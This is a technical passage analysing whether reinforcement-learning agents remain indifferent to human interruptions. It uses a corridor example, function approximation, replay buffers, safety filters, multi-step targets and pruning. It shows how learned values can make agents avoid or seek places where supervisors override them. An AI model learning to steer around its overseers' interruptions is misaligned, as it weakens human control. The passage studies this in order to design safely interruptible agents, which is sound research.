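Suppose the learner in the corridor task keeps a single number $w$ for Forward in both cells, and separate entries for everything else. The true values of Forward are 0.9 in cell 1 and 1 in cell 2, so merging them seems to save an entry with little loss of accuracy.

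Let the agent always intend Forward once it is inside, leaving exploration aside. Each trip into the corridor then contains one executed Forward in cell 1 and, on average, $1-p$ executed Forwards in cell 2. The update target is $0.9w$ in cell 1 and 1 in cell 2, and the errors balance when

$$(0.9w - w) + (1-p)(1-w) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{1-p}{1.1-p}$$

Enter leads to cell 1 with no reward, so its value is $0.9w$.

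| Probability of interruption $p$ | Shared value $w$ | Value of Enter | Choice at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.818 | Enter |
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.750 | Enter |
| 0.65 | 0.778 | 0.700 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.600 | Detour |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.450 | Detour |

Without a supervisor, the learned value of Enter is 0.818 instead of 0.81, a harmless approximation error. Any drop below 0.818 is due to the supervisor, and once $p$ passes 0.65, the drop changes the agent's choice. An algorithm that counts interruptions would switch at about 0.136, so Q-learning keeps some resistance here. But interruptions still push its values in the same direction, and the agent ends up avoiding the corridor because people interrupt it there.

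Exploration doesn't fix this. If the agent usually takes the detour and only occasionally enters the corridor, each visit still contributes one Forward in cell 1 for every $1-p$ in cell 2, on average, so the ratio doesn't change.

$w$ can fall to 0.5, even though the two values it stands for are 0.9 and 1, because of bootstrapping, the use of an estimate in the target for another estimate. Fitting $w$ directly to those true values, with the same weighting, would give $(0.9 + 1 - p)/(2 - p)$, which always lies between 0.9 and 1, and the value of Enter would never drop below 0.81. With bootstrapping, each update in cell 1 pulls $w$ towards a number 10% below its current value. Only the reward in cell 2 counteracts this pull, and the supervisor keeps the agent from collecting it.

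### An agent drawn into the corridor

The bias can equally run the other way. Let Forward pay 1 in cell 1 and 0 in cell 2, and let the detour pay 1.2. The true value of Enter is now 0.9, so a tabular learner takes the detour at every $p$. With one shared number, the target is $1 + 0.9w$ in cell 1 and 0 in cell 2, and the errors balance when

$$(1 + 0.9w - w) + (1-p)(0 - w) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{1}{1.1-p}$$

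The agent values Enter at $0.9/(1.1-p)$. This value is 0.818 without a supervisor and rises to 1.2 at $p = 0.35$. Above that point, the agent enters the corridor and earns 0.9, although it could have earned 1.2. At $p = 0.9$, it values Enter at 4.5, nearly four times the best return the task offers.

In this version the interruptions don't change the agent's reward, because Stop and Forward both give 0 in cell 2. So the usual explanation for seeking interruptions, that the supervisor acts better than the agent, doesn't apply. The overrides remove the evidence that the second Forward is worthless. As $p$ approaches 1, $w$ approaches 10, which is the value of collecting a reward of 1 at every step forever.

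Two corridors with the same layout and supervisor thus produce opposite errors. The sign of the error depends on whether the overridden pair would have raised or lowered the shared value, which a designer usually won't know in advance.

### When sharing does no harm

In both versions, one number had to stand for two different true values. Sharing as such is less of a problem. Return to the original rewards, and let Forward be worth $w$ in cell 2 and $cw$ in cell 1, for some constant $c$ that the designer fixes beforehand. There is still only one number to learn. The balance becomes

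$$c\,(0.9w - cw) + (1-p)(1-w) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{1-p}{(1-p) + c\,(c-0.9)}$$

At $c = 0.9$, the second term in the denominator is zero, so $w$ is exactly 1 and Enter is worth 0.81 at every $p$ below 1. Interruptions only slow learning, as in the tabular case.

| Ratio $c$ built into the features | Enter at $p=0$ | Enter at $p=0.5$ | Enter at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.750 | 0.450 |
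| 0.95 | 0.816 | 0.781 | 0.580 |
| 0.9, the true ratio | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| 0.85 | 0.799 | 0.836 | 1.330 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.750 | grows without limit |

Suppose some parameters reproduce the true Q-values exactly, a condition called realizability. With those parameters, the average error is zero at every state-action pair, so the weighted sum of these errors is zero however often each pair is visited. The true values therefore solve the projected Bellman equation under any visitation distribution, and hence under any supervisor.

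This is the best argument that indifference survives function approximation, and it is a good one. It requires coverage, meaning that every state-action pair keeps some share of the data, but the agent doesn't have to visit pairs equally or know that a supervisor exists. At $p = 1$ and $c = 0.9$, Forward never happens in cell 2, so the second term of the balance disappears and every non-negative $w$ is a solution. The true value is one of these solutions, but the data can't be used to tell which one.

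It also needs the features to be very close to correct, as the rows for 0.95 and 0.85 show. Without a supervisor, both give a value for Enter within about 0.01 of the correct one, but at $p = 0.9$ one is far too low and the other is far too high. In the formula, the effect of the misfit $c(c-0.9)$ depends on its size relative to $1-p$, so an approximation error too small to notice in ordinary training matters more as uninterrupted visits become rare. A designer who checks the network only at $p = 0$ would miss the problem.

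The weighting stops mattering under a stronger condition called Bellman completeness, which holds when applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any function in the class gives another function in the class. The projection then leaves the targets unchanged, because some weights can always produce them. The projected equation therefore reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation, whose only solution is the true one. Tables are complete in this sense, but the corridor with $c = 0.9$ isn't, because its targets are $0.9w$ and 1, which have the required ratio only when $w$ is already 1. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) lists completeness among the extra assumptions on which existing convergence guarantees rely.

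Neural networks complicate this because they learn their features from the data. At a stationary point of training, the same balance holds with the gradient of the Q-value in place of $x(s,a)$. If the network is large enough that the gradients at all the visited pairs are linearly independent, the errors can't cancel, so each must be zero. The network then behaves like a table on those pairs, which is a reason to expect larger networks to come closer to indifference. But an Atari agent encounters far more distinct screens than its network has parameters, and training always stops before every error is zero.

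### More than one resting point

Q-learning can have more than one solution even when its function approximator can represent the true Q-values exactly. In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Mehta and Meyn (2026) constructed a task with two states, two actions, a discount of 0.75, and costs instead of rewards. The learner has two weights, and setting them to $(1, 0)$ reproduces the true Q-values. But when the agent nearly always takes the action it currently rates best, the projected Bellman equation has a second solution close to $(0, 1)$. Both solutions are stable, so a learner that comes near either one tends to stay there. Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times from a chosen starting point between the two solutions, and the runs split roughly evenly between them.

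The second solution's policy has an expected cost of about 6.56 from the first state, against 2.92 for the optimal policy, calculated from the costs and transition probabilities that Mehta and Meyn list. It remains a solution because it is almost exactly right about the pairs that its own policy visits. It is wrong about an action that the policy avoids in the first state, in effect treating the immediate cost as 4.49 instead of 1.03. The agent tries that action so rarely that the error barely affects the weighted sum. When Mehta and Meyn made the agent act completely at random, the second solution disappeared and learning converged to the true values from every starting point.

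The supervisor of an interrupted agent therefore can't stop the true values from being a solution, but may influence which solution the agent reaches. Overrides that keep the agent away from some action make its data more like the near-greedy data in this example, while forcing it to try unfamiliar actions could have the opposite effect. El Mhamdi and colleagues raised the same concern about several tabular agents learning together, but with shared parameters it arises even for a single agent.

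Random data doesn't always solve the problem, though. Mehta and Meyn also give an example with a single weight, where the agent always acts at random. Depending on the features and costs, the projected equation has one stable solution, two solutions, one of them unstable, or no solution at all. A near-greedy agent does better in that example. They say no theory explains why random behaviour did so well in the two-weight task.

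### Whether learning settles at all

A learner's updates may have a good fixed point that the learner never reaches. The oldest positive convergence result is for a different problem from Q-learning's. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) studied a learner that uses linear features to estimate the long-run value of a process from one endless run of that same process. They proved that its weights converge with probability 1, described the limit, and bounded its error.

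The learner in that theorem estimates the value of the behaviour that generates its data, which for a supervised agent includes the overrides. Langlois and Everitt prove a matching result for their model. If the policy is held fixed, the value computed from executed next actions is the ordinary value of the policy as executed. The convergence proof therefore applies when the agent learns about its interruptions. To ignore them, the agent has to learn off-policy from data partly determined by the supervisor, and the proof does not extend to off-policy learning.

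Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook calls the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad. According to the lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation*, any two of these are fine together, but all three can make the weights grow without limit. The slides add that this can happen even with linear features and fixed target and behaviour policies.

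van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the mechanism with an example that goes back to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. Two states have estimated values $w$ and $2w$, all rewards are zero, and the first state leads to the second. If the learner updates only the first state, each step changes $w$ in proportion to

$$\gamma \cdot 2w - w = (2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

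For any discount above one half, this pushes $w$ away from its correct value of zero, because every increase in the first state's value raises its target by a larger amount. Updates to the second state would bring $w$ back down, and the learner diverges when it makes too few of them.

A supervisor who interrupts the agent in the second state causes that shortage. The last row of the corridor table, with $c = 0.5$, has the same pattern of features. Without interruptions the learner converges, but to a poor estimate of 0.563 for Enter. The estimate climbs as $p$ rises, and from about $p = 0.44$ the agent prefers the corridor. For $0.8 \le p < 1$, the projected equation has no solution and $w$ grows without bound. Sarsa, which uses executed next actions, converges in the same corridor at every $p$ because the interruptions shrink its target along with its data. But it values Enter at about 0.15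 when $p = 0.9$, so it is not indifferent to interruptions.

The best-known example of divergence comes from Leemon Baird in 1995, and for a long time many researchers took it to mean that linear Q-learning is unsafe in general. As late as 2023, *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023) noted that nobody knew whether the projected Bellman equation has a solution outside very special cases. Sean Meyn then proved that the weights stay bounded if the agent explores in a particular way. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, added a rate. Under their conditions, the expected squared size of the weights obeys a bound of the form

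$$\mathbb{E}\,\|w_t\|^2 \le (\text{a term that shrinks to zero}) \cdot \|w_0\|^2 + \text{a constant}$$

The unmodified algorithm's weights stayed bounded over ten runs of 1,500 steps on Baird's example, which has seven states, two actions, zero rewards and a discount of 0.99.

This improves on the earlier picture, but it offers little support for indifference to interruptions. The constant doesn't go to zero, so the theorem shows that the weights end up within a region, but not where in it. Interruptions could move the weights within that region without contradicting the theorem. Liu and colleagues contrast this result with tabular Q-learning, which they also prove converges to the true values under a similar exploration rule.

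The conditions also require the agent to choose actions by a softmax rule, which favours actions with higher estimated values, and the rule must be close to greedy with a small amount of uniform exploration. When a supervisor overrides the agent, the executed action no longer depends on the agent's estimates, so the data can violate the rule even if the agent's intended actions follow it. In the corridor with $c = 0.5$, this violation makes a near-greedy agent diverge when a supervisor overrides it nine times in ten, although the same agent learns stably on its own.

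Whether a learner converges to a resting point also depends on its update rule and step size. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) compares linear Q-learning with projected value iteration, which refits the weights to frozen targets in each round. In one example, Q-learning reaches the solution in a single step, while each round of refitting multiplies the error by about −4. In another, with one state and one action, refitting shrinks the error by 10% per round, while Q-learning multiplies it by −4 per step because its step size is too large. Both algorithms have the same resting point in each example, so showing that the true values are a resting point doesn't by itself show that a given system will find them.

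Liu and colleagues also cite a 2023 proof that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard even when the true values are linear in the given features. If that is right, realizability alone is unlikely to yield an efficient algorithm that works in every task.

### How deep networks behave

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often the deadly triad causes trouble in practice. They ran 336 variants of the deep Q-network on 57 Atari games, three times each. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They counted a run as soft-diverging if any estimate exceeded that bound. Soft divergence was common, occurring in 61% of runs of plain Q-learning without a target network. But no run diverged without limit, and estimates that climbed past a million typically fell back below 100. The two-state example behaves similarly when the learner gets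 a second adjustable parameter, with its estimates shooting up and then settling at the correct values.

Two of their comparisons bear on interruptions. The first trains the learner more often on stored transitions with large errors, which changes the visitation distribution but not the game. The heaviest skew raised the share of runs with soft divergence from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning, and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning, a variant that corrects a tendency to overestimate. A supervisor skews the data differently, but this is direct evidence that the values deep networks learn depend on how the data is weighted. It doesn't show how large an effect a given rate of interruption would have.

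The second comparison varies the size of the network. Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less. With plain Q-learning, however, soft divergence rose from 53% of runs for small networks to 67% for larger ones, although the larger networks still played better. There is some theoretical reason to expect larger networks to restore the tabular guarantee, but these divergence rates don't support it.

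Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a deep Q-network can also learn poorly from data another network collected. They trained pairs of networks on Atari games, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Only one, the active network, chose actions during training, but both received the same batches of transitions in the same order. A tabular learner in the passive role would do fine with enough data, but the passive networks generally did much worse than the active ones. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over 57 games. In about 12 of the games, the passive network badly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

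To test whether different starting weights caused the failure, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one network for part of the run, then froze it and used it to generate training data for an exact copy. The copy started as a competent player and learned from data generated by its own initial policy, but its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games.

Bootstrapping mattered less than the deadly triad would suggest. When the passive network used the active network's update targets, its overestimates disappeared, but in most games it still failed to learn to play well. The copied network's performance collapsed even when it trained on observed returns instead of estimated values. It predicted those returns accurately on the data it had, but it extrapolated wrongly to actions that the data rarely contained, and a few overestimates there were enough to ruin the policy.

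Ostrovski and colleagues found that the gap narrowed when the active agent explored more randomly. In small control tasks such as balancing a pole, the gap was smaller for wider networks and larger for deeper ones. When the passive network used all but the last layer of the active one, and so trained only a linear function of good features, it performed about as well as the active network. The gap also shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own actions, and it disappeared at 50%.

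An interrupted agent is partly passive, since some of its data records what the supervisor chose. The agent's overall share of the choices can be a misleading way to apply the mixing result. Few supervisors override an agent more than half of the time, but they may override it almost always in one state. In the corridor, an agent that always enters takes three steps per episode, and the supervisor can replace only the last. At $p = 0.99$ the agent chooses 67% of its executed actions overall, well above the half that closed the gap in the Atari games, but only 1% of those in cell 2. The network's value for Forward there depends on that 1% and on extrapolation from elsewhere. If the value is too high, the agent's data can reveal the error only on the rare visits when nobody stops it.

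## What does experience replay change?

A replay buffer holds the data used to fit the shared parameters, so its contents determine how much weight each kind of experience gets. A supervisor can distort that weighting by interrupting the agent. Replay also requires choices that don't come up when an agent learns from each step once and discards it: which action to record, how many rewards to add up in a target, how long to keep old data, and whether to keep interrupted data.

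Replay itself doesn't distort a table's values. Learning the value of Forward in cell 2 requires transitions in which Forward happened there, and old transitions work as well as new ones if the task hasn't changed. One-step Q-learning on executed actions therefore still gives Enter a value of 0.81. Problems come from how people fill and use the buffer, and most of them affect tables as well as networks.

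### Which action to record

So far, the learner in the corridor has recorded executed actions. If the buffer holds intended actions instead, an overridden step is recorded as a Forward with zero reward, and Enter has value $0.81(1-p)$, the same as under Sarsa.

Q-learning on intended actions only partly resembles Sarsa. In the version of the corridor where cell 2 also offers Creep, which pays 0.9 and never triggers the supervisor, Sarsa takes the detour at $p = 0.5$. Q-learning values Forward at 0.5 and Creep at 0.9, so Enter is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$, and the agent enters and creeps. Its choices match those of reward maximisation as long as the override depends only on the state and the intended action. Changing one field in the buffer therefore moves the algorithm from the Bellman objective, which Langlois and Everitt showed has neither adversarial incentive, to an objective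 that has both.

Engineers face this choice whenever they train an agent behind a safety filter, a program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it looks unsafe. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe four kinds of record:

- the intended action;
- the intended action, with a penalty subtracted from the reward whenever the filter steps in;
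- the executed action;
- two records for each corrected step, one with the penalised intended action and one with the executed action.

Their survey lists 17 general-purpose systems that correct an action after the agent has chosen it. Eleven record the intended action, six of them with a penalty, and two record the executed action. The other four don't fit this classification. So the usual practice in this field breaks indifference, and the penalty is meant to break it. In the corridor, a penalty of 0.5 per override lowers the value of Forward in cell 2 to $1 - 1.5p$, and the agent takes the detour when $p$ is about 0.09 or higher.

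These designers mostly want that result because their filter stays on after training, so the agent should learn to work with it. *FAITH* (2026) trains the policy on its intended actions and on the returns that the filtered system produced, explicitly so that the policy can adapt to interventions.

Krasowski and colleagues also compared the four records using five learning algorithms, with ten random seeds each. On a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its position, the penalised record gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Recording the executed action helped when the filter substituted the nearest safe action, and hurt when it substituted a random safe one. The harm was most visible with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm designed for data from its current policy.

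Krasowski and colleagues' pendulum task shows that the choice between recording executed and intended actions affects some algorithms more than others. In these runs, a filter replaced unsafe actions with the nearest safe one. After training on executed actions, PPO with discrete actions averaged a reward of −0.52, and the filter altered 28% of its steps. After training on intended actions, it averaged −0.15, with 3% of steps altered. TD3, which learns off-policy from a replay buffer, averaged −0.07 with either record and needed no corrections. Krasowski and colleagues recommend executed actions only for off-policy methods. Indifference requires recording executed actions, so the learners that use replay are also the ones that lose the least performance by meeting that requirement.

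All these scores measure reward with the filter still switched on, so a good score doesn't show that the agent learned the values of the unfiltered task. With the penalised record, a good score probably shows that the agent learned to avoid interventions instead, since it was penalised for triggering the filter and now rarely does so.

### The next action matters too

Recording the executed action isn't enough, because the update target also needs a next action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, recommends training the critic (the network that estimates values) on the executed action, because otherwise it credits outcomes to actions that never happened. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores both the policy's action and the executed one in its buffer, and trains its critic on the executed one. To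 compute the target, it also draws a next action from the policy and passes it through the filter.

If the corridor's supervisor worked like this filter, the target for Forward in cell 1 would be 0 on a fraction $p$ of visits, and Enter would again be worth $0.81(1-p)$. Using the unfiltered next action in the target would restore Enter's value to 0.81. If the buffer stores both actions, the designer can switch to that target later without collecting new data.

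One reason to filter the next action is that the critic has no data on actions the filter always blocks, so a target that uses their values relies on a guess. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that a critic trained only on safe actions learns nothing meaningful about unsafe ones. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes the same gap for a critic that predicts whether a robot will stay safe. A cautious policy fills that critic's replay buffer, so the buffer contains few of the task-oriented actions the critic will have to evaluate once the robot is at work.

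Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training an agent whose actions pass through a filter. A designer can treat the filter as part of the environment and learn the value of intended actions, or treat it as part of the policy, learn the value of executed actions and filter the next action too. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both approaches have the same optimal values, which are the best any policy can achieve with the filter in place. Switching between them therefore doesn't make an agent indifferent to interruptions.

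The two approaches do differ in how well they train. With TD3, treating the filter as part of the environment did clearly better on three of four tasks, while the second approach was slightly ahead on a pendulum. Several runs of the second approach failed to converge because the filter maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one, so small changes to the intended action often have no effect and give the policy no direction in which to improve. With extra penalty terms, the second approach usually matched or beat the first but took 3 to 12 times the computing time.

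Action masks cause a similar problem. A mask removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so the intended and executed actions are the same and there is no question of which to record. But in the masked deep Q-network that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the maximum in the target is also taken only over permitted actions. If a mask removes Forward from cell 2 on a fraction $p$ of visits, the target for Forward in cell 1 averages $0.9(1-p)$, and Enter is again worth $0.81(1-p)$. Q-learning with correct records and a one-step target is therefore not indifferent to interruptions in this case.

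### Targets that add up several rewards

The Q-learning target so far has contained one observed reward, followed by an estimate. Many replay-based agents use a multi-step return instead, which sums $n$ observed rewards before it turns to an estimate:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n},a')$$

Only $r_t$ comes from the recorded action. The later rewards depend on what happened afterwards, including anything the supervisor did. The target therefore follows the executed actions for its first $n$ steps, as Langlois and Everitt's empirical policy value does, and then assumes that the agent takes its own best action.

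Three steps are enough to reach the end of the corridor, so the target from Enter is $0 + 0 + 0.81 \times 1 = 0.81$ if the supervisor does not interrupt the agent and 0 otherwise. Its average is $0.81(1-p)$. This average depends on $p$ even if the buffer stores executed actions and the agent keeps a perfect table, because the episode ends before the target can include the maximum that protects one-step Q-learning.

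Even with short multi-step returns, the supervisor's effect can spread beyond the last few steps before an override, because once it is in one state's value, later updates carry it further back. In this corridor, Enter keeps its value of 0.81 under two-step targets, since its target collects two zeros and then uses the value of the best action in cell 2, which is 1. But the two-step target for Forward in cell 1 includes the reward from cell 2 and averages $0.9(1-p)$. If the corridor had one more cell before cell 1, the target for Enter would use that value, and Enter would be worth $0.729(1-p)$ instead of 0.729.

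Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combines six extensions of the deep Q-network, uses three-step targets. So does Ape-X, which spreads data collection over many machines, while R2D2, which adds a recurrent memory, uses five-step targets. All three learn from replay buffers without correcting for differences between the recorded actions and those the agent would now choose. Designers accept the resulting bias because longer targets spread reward information to earlier states faster, and because the bias has usually been tolerable in Atari games. Some corrections can keep overrides out of the target. Without such a correction, the result that Q-learning is safely interruptible doesn't apply to Rainbow, although people usually describe Rainbow as a form of Q-learning.

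When a learner relies this heavily on observed rewards, it can make no difference which action is recorded. Markgraf and colleagues show this for A2C, a policy-gradient method that learns one value per state and judges an action by the rewards and state values that follow it. Treating the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy produces exactly the same updates at every step, and in both cases the rewards come from the filtered run.

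### Data from an earlier supervisor

Supervisors might interrupt a new robot constantly and later hardly at all, while the replay buffer still contains transitions from the early period. This is harmless for tabular one-step Q-learning.

With one shared number $w$ for Forward in both cells it isn't, because the balance of errors depends on the contents of the buffer:

$$w = \frac{q}{q + 0.1}$$

Here $q$ is the share of stored passes through cell 2 in which nobody interrupted the agent. If the supervisor's habits never change, $q$ is $1-p$. Otherwise, $q$ depends on both past and present interruption rates.

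Suppose the supervisor interrupted 90% of passes for a long time and has now left for good. The table shows the value of Enter as newer passes replace the old ones, assuming training settles at each stage. The last column is for a learner that has a full table, uses three-step targets and values Enter at $0.81q$.

| Share of stored passes from after the supervisor left | $q$ | Enter, shared number, one-step | Enter, full table, three-step |
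|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.450 | 0.081 |
| 25% | 0.325 | 0.688 | 0.263 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.762 | 0.446 |
| 75% | 0.775 | 0.797 | 0.628 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.818 | 0.810 |

The one-step learner returns to the corridor once about 28% of the stored passes are new. The three-step learner needs about 85%.

Getting those new passes may take a while, because the agent has learned to take the detour. Suppose it entered the corridor in every episode during the old period and now enters in only 5% of episodes, by exploration. About 88% of the episodes in the buffer must then be replaced before the one-step learner stops preferring the detour, and about 99% for the three-step learner. The old interruptions keep the agent out of the corridor, so it adds few new passes to outweigh them. With the deep Q-network's buffer of a million frames, the delay could be long, though it is finite as long as the agent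 keeps exploring and the buffer keeps discarding its oldest data.

Prioritised replay changes the proportions again by drawing transitions with large errors more often. One might expect it to make matters worse, but in the corridor it helps. Let the chance of drawing a transition be proportional to the size of its error raised to a power $\kappa$, with priorities kept up to date. The errors then balance when

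$$(0.1w)^{1+\kappa} = q\,(1-w)^{1+\kappa}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{q^{1/(1+\kappa)}}{q^{1/(1+\kappa)} + 0.1}$$

Since $q$ is at most 1, the root is at least as large as $q$, so the learner behaves as if fewer passes had been interrupted. At $q = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 1$, Enter is worth 0.684 instead of 0.45. The agent still prefers the detour there, but it enters the corridor at interruption rates up to about 0.88, compared with 0.65 under uniform sampling. Prioritised replay helps because the rarer pair has the larger error and is therefore sampled more often than under uniform sampling, which partly offsets its rarity.

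Two things limit this benefit. Prioritised replay usually includes weights that scale down updates from over-sampled transitions to recover the results of uniform sampling. Applied in full, these weights also restore the supervisor's influence, and $w$ returns to $q/(q+0.1)$. In the Atari experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues, stronger prioritisation also made impossibly high value estimates more common, so a designer can't rely on prioritisation to bring a deep network closer to the true values.

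El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest a different kind of selective replay, which would more often replay observations made when nobody had interrupted the agents for a long time. They worry that a neural network will otherwise overfit the states into which interruptions push the agent. They think this replay scheme is likely to solve the problem, but don't test it. It would reduce the weight on states that come after an override, but would do little for the corridor, where the distortion comes from steps taken before an override. When the agent moves Forward from cell 1, the time since the last interruption is the same whether or not the supervisor is about to step in.

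### Deleting interrupted data

A designer could instead discard every episode that contains an override, including the steps before the override. This works in the plain corridor. Each remaining trip has one Forward in cell 1 and one in cell 2, so $q$ is 1, $w$ returns to 0.909, and Enter is worth 0.818, the value that the same learner reaches with no supervisor. Discarding these episodes also corrects three-step targets, since every remaining trip ends with a reward of 1.

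But deletion works only because the supervisor interrupts at random. Suppose that cell 2 is slippery on half of all passes, that the agent can see this on arrival, and that Forward gives a reward of 0 when the cell is slippery. The supervisor overrides the agent on 90% of the slippery passes and never on the dry ones. Half of all trips fail with or without a supervisor, so Enter is worth $0.5 \times 0.81 = 0.405$, and the agent should take the detour, which is worth 0.7. Out of 100 trips, deletion keeps all 50 dry ones and only 5 slippery ones. A table trained on these 55 trips gives Enter a value of $0.81 \times 50/55 = 0.736$, so the agent enters and, without interruptions, gets an average reward of only 0.405.

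Orseau and Armstrong warned about removing histories in this way. Here, the designer deletes data to remove the supervisor's influence, but the deletion introduces that influence. Without it, tabular one-step Q-learning would have correctly valued Enter at 0.405.

Deleting only the overridden steps is less drastic. The next table compares the value of Enter under each policy for learners that use one-step targets and executed actions. The supervisor interrupts 90% of all passes in the plain corridor and 90% of slippery passes in the slippery corridor.

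| What the designer deletes | Plain, full table | Plain, shared number | Slippery and visible, full table | Slippery but hidden, full table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81 | 0.450 | 0.405 | 0.736 |
| Overridden steps | 0.81 | 0.450 | 0.405 | 0.736 |
| Whole interrupted episodes | 0.81 | 0.818 | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| Learned with no supervisor | 0.81 | 0.818 | 0.405 | 0.405 |

No row matches the last one in every column. In the hidden case, as with the unseen obstacle described earlier, the overrides have already removed most of the bad outcomes of Forward before the designer deletes anything.

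Deleting overridden steps changes nothing in these examples, because an overridden step affects only the value of Stop in cell 2. Deletion helps when the record would otherwise be wrong. If the buffer holds intended actions, deleting the overridden steps leaves only the cases where Forward took effect, and the value of Enter returns to 0.81 in a table. Deletion also helps when the agent's list of actions doesn't include the override, because it at least avoids crediting the agent's choice with the result. Krasowski and colleagues had this problem with their backup controller, which could choose actions that a discrete agent didn't have, and they left executed-action records out of that part of their comparison. A person who takes the wheel from an agent with five steering commands would cause the same problem.

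### When pruning is sound for several learners

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that deleting interrupted steps, which they call pruning, can restore indifference when several agents learn at once and each observes only its own action. Their example without pruning is a game with two agents, A and B, and two actions, 0 and 1. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. The supervisor's overrides make A play 0 and B play 1, each with probability $\theta$. If B currently prefers action 1, it plays 0 only when it explores and nobody interrupts it. So when A plays 0, its chance of a reward is

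$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-\theta)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that B picks a random action. A's value for action 0 therefore depends on how often the supervisor interrupts B, even though A uses one-step Q-learning and records its own executed actions. Bob's car had the same problem with Adam's braking.

To prune, every agent needs a signal at the end of each step that tells it whether anyone was interrupted, and it skips the update if so. In the game, A's chance of a reward from action 0 on the remaining steps is $\varepsilon/2$, whatever $\theta$ is. The general proof relies on the fact that, once the state and the joint action are given, the outcome of a step carries no further information about whether an interruption took place:

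$$\Pr(\Theta \mid s', r, s, a) = \Pr(\Theta \mid s, a)$$

Here $\Theta$ indicates whether the supervisor interrupted any agent on that step, and $a$ lists the actions all agents executed. El Mhamdi and colleagues also show how pruning fails without this condition. If a designer deletes every transition into some state, the agent learns that it can't reach that state.

This explains why their theorem doesn't conflict with Orseau and Armstrong's warning. In the slippery corridor, deleting a whole interrupted episode also deletes the agent's earlier move out of cell 1. The condition fails because leading to a slippery cell affects whether that move stays in the data. Deleting only the override in cell 2 leaves the earlier move in place, and the condition holds as long as the agent can see that the floor is slippery.

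Pruning also discards experience, so the agents must explore enough for every combination of actions to keep occurring without interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that one sufficient schedule is to decrease both the exploration rate and the probability of ignoring the supervisor in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. If the constant of proportionality is 1, an agent would still ignore about 7% of its supervisor's commands after a million steps. The researchers designed this schedule for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect a faster decrease to be sufficient in practice.

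The supervisor must also decide before the agents choose, as it does in their model, whereas safety filters decide afterwards. Suppose that in the matching game a filter blocks 99% of the steps on which both agents propose action 1, and that B proposes 1 on 95% of steps. Without the filter, action 1 would earn A an average of 0.95. Pruning removes the blocked steps but keeps all the mismatches, so A's estimate for action 1 falls to about 0.16. Pruning removes the override from the data, but A's values still depend on how often the filter blocks.

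## Do target networks and policy networks keep the agent's own next action in the update?

A target network makes a deep Q-network compute its update targets from older Q-values, but the targets still take a maximum over next actions, so the supervisor's actions don't enter them. The supervisor still influences the visitation distribution. Other deep algorithms train a separate policy network to choose actions, and some of them replace the maximum with rewards the agent actually received, including rewards received during interruptions.

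### A different path to the same values

Take the corridor with one shared number $w$ for Forward in both cells, and let $w^-$ be the frozen copy. The targets are $0.9w^-$ in cell 1 and 1 in cell 2, and cell 2 has weight $1-p$. A learner that fits $w$ fully to these targets before refreshing the copy gets

$$w = \frac{0.9\,w^- + 1 - p}{2 - p}$$

Setting $w = w^-$ gives the fixed point $(1-p)/(1.1-p)$, the same as without a target network. At $p = 0.9$, a learner that starts at 0 moves to 0.091, 0.165 and 0.226 as it converges to 0.5, where the agent takes the detour.

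Each refresh multiplies the remaining error by $0.9/(2-p)$, which is 0.45 without a supervisor ($p = 0$) and about 0.82 at $p = 0.9$. Starting from 0, the learner comes within 0.01 of its fixed point after 6 refreshes without a supervisor and after 20 at $p = 0.9$. Stopping each fit early changes the speed of convergence again, but not the fixed point, because the average correction there is already zero.

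With a full table, the same procedure gives Forward its correct value in cell 2 after one refresh and in cell 1 after two, and Enter reaches 0.81 after three, at any $p$ below 1. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, prove the general version. If $E_n$ is the worst error in the table after $n$ refreshes, then on average

$$E_{n+1} \le \gamma E_n + \eta_n$$

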